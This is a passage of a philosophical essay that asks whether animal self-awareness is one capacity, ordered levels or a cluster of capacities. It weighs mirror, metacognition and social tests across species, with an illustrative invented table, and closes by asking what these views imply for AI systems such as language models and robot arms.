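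If the reply is right, damage to the core should harm performance on every test. Disrupting area 45a in the prefrontal cortex made macaques avoid gambling on their own performance. Researchers could train macaques to use a mirror, disrupt the same area and repeat the mark test. If the monkeys still passed, area 45a would not be the core, though some other area might be.

The weakest premise is that the tests are valid. Veit, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, consider it unclear how far mirror tests measure selfhood, because an animal might pass by learning to use the mirror to guide its movements. Psychologists often check a test by comparing it with other tests of the same thing, but that doesn't help here because the dispute is over whether these tests measure the same thing. Researchers can avoid this circularity only by judging each test separately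 and ruling out the ways of passing it without self-awareness. They have done this more thoroughly for macaques' uncertainty tests than for most of the others.

When a species passes some tests of self-awareness and fails others, the one it fails is usually the mirror test. Macaques monitor their memories, and dogs step off a mat when their own weight stops them from lifting it, but both fail with mirrors. No species is well established as recognising itself in a mirror but failing a good test of body awareness or uncertainty monitoring. The cleaner wrasse, whose metacognition has not been tested, could turn out to be one.

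The argument therefore doesn't yet refute the one-capacity view, although its conclusion may be true.

### What each view predicts

Suppose researchers gave 100 species two perfectly fair tests, one of bodily and one of social self-awareness. These invented results show what the four views predict:

| View | Pass both | Pass only the body test | Pass only the social test | Fail both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
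| One capacity | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Ordered levels, body first | 30 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Cluster | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| Unrelated capacities | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If there is one capacity, every species passes both tests or fails both. If an animal must have bodily self-awareness before it can have the social kind, no species passes only the social test. On the cluster view, species can pass either test alone, but those that pass one are more likely to pass the other. Here, 35 of the 50 species that pass the body test also pass the social test, compared with 15 of the 50 that fail it. If the capacities are unrelated, passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing the other.

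A correlation alone can't distinguish levels from a cluster. In this example, the correlation between the tests is 0.43 for ordered levels and 0.40 for the cluster. The difference is in the column for species that pass only the social test, which should be empty if there is an order. One well-documented species in that column would be worth more than a large number of species that pass both tests. (A few accidental passes could put species there even if the order were right, so the documentation would have to be good.)

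Correlations between species are hard to interpret. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans probably inherited their abilities from a common ancestor, so their successes are not three independent pieces of evidence. General intelligence may also help a species do well on tests of different kinds of self-awareness, which would make unrelated capacities look like a cluster.

### Gallup and Kohda on what requires what

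Gallup comes closest to treating self-awareness as one capacity. Kohda and colleagues point out that his 1970 paper claimed only that chimpanzees recognise themselves and that macaques apparently don't. Gallup later inferred much more from self-recognition, including the ability to think about one's own past and future, to attribute mental states to others and to reflect on death. On his view, an animal that can't recognise itself should have none of these abilities.

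Kohda and colleagues propose that private self-awareness, which they think cleaner wrasses have, is a basic process that may be necessary for theory of mind, metacognition and mental time travel. If so, we can infer that an animal with any of these abilities is self-aware, but a self-aware animal need not have any of them. This is a version of the ordered-levels view, with private self-awareness near the bottom. Below it they place public self-awareness, whose simplest form links an animal's movements with what it senses and might be as old as the common ancestor of worms, insects and vertebrates.

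Gallup and Kohda disagree less than this suggests. Both think that understanding other minds requires self-awareness, but they trust different tests. Ravens fail the mark test, so Gallup would presumably doubt that they understand what a rival sees. Kohda would trust the peephole test instead and conclude that ravens are self-aware.

The main problem with Kohda's proposal is that "private self-awareness" seems to mean two things. In the discussion of cleaner wrasses, it means having a mental image of oneself, such as of one's own face. Metacognition doesn't seem to require such an image, since a macaque can notice that it has forgotten a picture without knowing what it looks like itself. In the conclusion, the term means that an animal can understand causal relationships and has mental states. Metacognition does require mental states, since there would otherwise be nothing to monitor, but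 an animal can have them without being aware of itself.

### Layers and grades

De Waal suggests that self-awareness might develop in layers, like an onion. He rejects what he calls the "Big Bang" theory, on which it appeared suddenly in a handful of species. Complex abilities evolve in small steps, he argues, so we shouldn't expect all-or-nothing differences between related species. On his view, no animal would entirely lack self-awareness, because even a monkey has to know whether it is too heavy for a branch or strong enough to win a fight.

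Some of his evidence comes from animals that fail the mark test but don't treat their reflections as strangers. In one experiment, he and his colleagues showed capuchins a mirror, a familiar monkey or an unfamiliar one. Females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflections as with strangers, and males about 11 times as much. The difference appeared the first time they saw the mirror, so they had not learned it during the experiment. This is good evidence that an animal can respond to its reflection in a way that falls between mistaking it for a rival and recognising itself. It is weaker evidence of partial self-awareness, because a reflection returns every friendly look immediately, and capuchins might like any monkey that did the same.

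Layers built on one another have an order because each needs the one beneath it. De Waal ranks species mainly by how they respond to mirrors, with humans and great apes at the top and macaques, and perhaps cleaner wrasses, in the middle. Macaques' skill at judging their own memories has no obvious place in this ranking. De Waal also wants many more tests, including some that don't rely on sight. But if species ranked differently on different tests, they would not fit on a single scale. Self-awareness could still be gradual, because each of several capacities could come in degrees.

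Birch and colleagues take this approach to consciousness. They think it barely makes sense to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus, because species differ along several dimensions: how richly they perceive things, how finely they evaluate them as good or bad, how unified their experience is at one moment, how integrated it is over time, and selfhood. Each species therefore has a profile instead of a rank. The dimensions may correlate, but they have to be distinct. Selfhood and integration over time count as distinct because we can imagine an animal with a continuous stream of experience and no awareness of itself as the one having it.

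Within selfhood, however, Birch and colleagues keep a single scale with three grades:

1. The animal registers the difference between itself and the world.
2. It is aware of its own body as a lasting object, which they think a mark test plausibly requires.
3. It is aware of itself as the subject of a stream of experiences, which they regard as mind-reading turned inward.

Ravens may be a counterexample to this order. Birch and colleagues treat the use of one's own experience to predict what others will see as evidence relevant to the third grade. The ravens at the peephole seem to have done this, yet ravens fail a test that requires only the second. If both results are sound, ravens have the third grade without the second, which the order rules out. Birch and colleagues say that if the components of perception correlate poorly, researchers may need to compare species on each component separately.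 Researchers could treat selfhood the same way.

It is also unclear whether the lowest level counts as self-awareness. Millière's *Are There Degrees of Self-Consciousness?* starts from the observation that many philosophers find self-consciousness in all ordinary experience, although people are not always thinking about themselves. These philosophers usually mean something more minimal than such thought, which could be either a small amount of the same thing or only an ingredient of it, as flour is an ingredient of bread. If registering one's own movements is only an ingredient, there may be a real order from bees to humans, but the bees would not be slightly self-aware.

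### Types and patterns

DeGrazia denies that self-awareness is a single phenomenon, but he sees connections among his four types. Besides linking bodily self-awareness to introspection, he argues that an animal with a narrative identity must be able to introspect, because it remembers experiences and forms intentions. He thinks a memory of an experience would be useless to an animal that didn't recognise it as a memory, and that it makes no sense for an animal to have an intention it doesn't recognise as one.

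The claim about memory seems too strong. A jay that vividly recalls burying a worm has to treat the event as past, or it might act as if it still held the worm. But it could do that, and dig in the right place, without thinking that it is remembering. Still, the claim gives DeGrazia's view a testable consequence, that no animal should have a narrative identity but lack introspection.

Gallagher (2013), in *A Pattern Theory of Self*, drops all such requirements, at least for the general theory. He lists eight kinds of feature that can contribute to a self, including a body that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, a sense of controlling one's actions, moods, relationships, life stories and possessions. None is necessary, but enough of them together make a self. A feature belongs on the list if at least one set of features is enough for a self with it but not without it.

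Gallagher models his account of the self on emotion. Fear typically involves changes in the body, an urge to flee or freeze, a facial expression and a feeling, but someone who represses fear may have all of these except the feeling. Similarly, some features of a self can be present without others. Gallagher notes that some people with schizophrenia lose the sense that they control their own actions but keep the sense that their bodies are their own.

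*A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals* (2025) extends the theory to other species. Each feature comes in degrees, and none underlies all the others. For example, chimpanzees have highly developed social features, while octopuses may have minimal social features but make remarkable use of objects around them.

This framework is a useful reminder of how much mirror tests leave out, but it is a theory of the self, not of self-awareness. Under it, a hermit crab's reliance on its shell is a feature of the crab's self, whether or not the crab is aware of itself. The theory permits every combination of features and doesn't predict how often they will occur together, so it is hard to think of a test result that would count against it, and we can't distinguish it from the view that the capacities are unrelated.

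### What could hold a cluster together?

The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of kinds would let the cluster view explain why the items in the cluster occur together, rather than just list them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, some philosophers think a natural kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for belonging to it. The usual example is gold, whose essence is having atoms with 79 protons. Boyd proposed that some kinds are instead homeostatic property clusters, groups of properties that tend to occur together because shared causes keep them together. Tigers usually have stripes, four legs and long teeth because they descend from the same ancestors and breed with one another, but an animal can lack one of these properties, such as a fourth leg, and still be a tiger.

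Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomes this theory and contrasts it with the older idea of family resemblance. Games, the standard example of that idea, overlap in various ways but may have no feature in common. The difference affects what we can predict. Someone who glimpses a tiger's stripes has good reason to expect the teeth, because the same causes produce both, but knowing that a game uses a ball doesn't help much in predicting whether it has teams. Buckner, in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, uses the idea of a cluster to define cognition, arguing that behaviour that cognition controls tends to display a set of characteristic properties.

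If self-awareness is a cluster of this kind, something must cause its components to occur together. Having a body is one candidate. DeGrazia describes Andrew Barron and Colin Klein's proposal about how active animals work out which changes in what they sense come from their own movements. Doing this once, in a single model of themselves in space, takes less computation than doing it separately for each sense. The same model helps an animal find its way to places it can't see and choose between competing needs, so a better model could improve several abilities together. This might explain why different kinds of bodily self-awareness occur together, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would occur alongside the ability to monitor one's memory.

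Development is another possible shared cause. Toddlers begin to recognise themselves, to notice when their bodies are in the way and to comfort other people at about the same age. Upbringing also seems to matter to chimpanzees, since those Gallup studied that were raised in isolation did badly on mirror tests. If growing up with companions is a shared cause, chimpanzees that grew up alone should also be worse at judging their own uncertainty. Researchers could test this without isolating more chimpanzees, because some in sanctuaries spent their early years alone in laboratories or private homes.

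Social life might also have linked the components during evolution. Kohda and colleagues report that a cleaner wrasse can interact with its clients up to 3,000 times a day. They suggest that perceiving each client as an agent may sharpen the wrasse's perception of its own agency, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether complex social lives favour self-awareness. Orangutans live mostly alone yet recognise themselves, though even a solitary animal has to deal with neighbours, mates and predators.

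The best evidence for a cluster concerns self-recognition and social understanding, which Krachun and colleagues found together in chimpanzees. The evidence that metacognition belongs to the same cluster is weak. Macaques do about as well as great apes on uncertainty tests but not on mirror tests, and no one seems to have given both to a large group of chimpanzees. Perhaps only declarative metacognition, in which an animal thinks of its knowledge as knowledge, belongs in the cluster.

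Even if researchers found no shared causes, "self-awareness" could still be a useful category. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that Boyd's theory neglects many kinds, so a category might be scientifically legitimate without fitting that theory. But we would no longer have a reason to expect an animal with one component to have another.

### One component in an AI system

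The cluster view allows an AI system to have one component of self-awareness without the others, and it limits what we can infer from finding one. In the invented results for a cluster, a species that passes the body test has a 70 per cent chance of passing the social test, compared with 50 per cent for a species we know nothing about. The extra 20 points depend on whatever makes the two abilities occur together in animals. A language model has no body, no childhood and no companions it grew up with. If those are what link the abilities in animals, passing or failing one test is little evidence about the model's other abilities.

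Strong correlations between AI models' scores would not show that the components depend on one another as they might in animals. General ability could raise a model's scores on all the components. A language model also learns from text written by people, who generally have all the components, so it may talk like someone who has them all even if it has none.

A single result would be more informative if one of the other views were right. If self-awareness were one capacity, passing one valid test would establish it in a machine or a monkey, though it would be hard to find a test valid for both. If bodily self-awareness were the lowest level and everything else depended on it, a language model without a body could not have metacognition. Yet some models can predict, to a limited extent, which questions they are likely to get wrong. Robot arms, by contrast, model their own bodies but don't estimate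 whether their judgements are right.

These machines are good evidence that a simple body model and simple uncertainty monitoring can each exist without the other. They don't show that the two are separate in animals, because engineers built the robots and the language models for different purposes. Someone who believes in ordered levels could reply that the order describes how minds evolved, not what every possible mind requires. That claim is more plausible, but it doesn't imply anything about what an AI system must have.

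### Does a component need a subject?

An isolated component may not count as self-awareness unless it belongs to a subject, someone who is aware. In a note, DeGrazia excludes AI systems because they may have linguistic abilities but lack consciousness and self-awareness. He also says that ants and bees, though social, have no social self-awareness if they are not conscious. By this standard, a robot arm with an accurate model of its own shape has a model of an arm, and we call it a self-model only because we know which arm the model controls.

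Gallagher would reject the assumption that there must be a subject behind the components. He argues that a self is just enough of certain features organised in a certain pattern, so the features don't belong to something that exists independently of them. Anyone who insists on a further subject also has to say what it is. According to *The body social*, philosophers have taken the self to be a substance, a concept, a narrative or a process, and some deny that it exists.

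This reply is reasonable for a system with many components, but it doesn't help one with a single component. On Gallagher's theory, a self requires a sufficient set of features, and a body model alone would presumably not be enough. The robot arm would therefore not have a self, even though its body model is part of one in other creatures.

We could instead separate self-awareness from consciousness. Both come in many forms, and *Mirror, mirror* recommends asking how a particular form of one relates to a particular form of the other. In *The varieties of selflessness*, Millière distinguishes six notions of self-consciousness and argues that consciousness requires none of them, because each is plausibly missing from some conscious states. If so, there can be experience without self-awareness. But the objection concerns whether there can be self-awareness without experience, which this argument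 doesn't settle.

I think the objection confuses two ways a component can belong to something. When a language model passes a question to a teammate because it would probably get it wrong, it may be using a signal about its own answers to decide what to do. The signal belongs to the model in the sense that it concerns the model and guides what it does, whether or not the model feels anything. That is enough to make the signal useful and worth testing for. If self-awareness also requires experience, we can't tell from choices alone whether a model or a macaque is self-aware. But macaques have brains and behaviour much like ours, which gives us independent reasons to think they have experiences.
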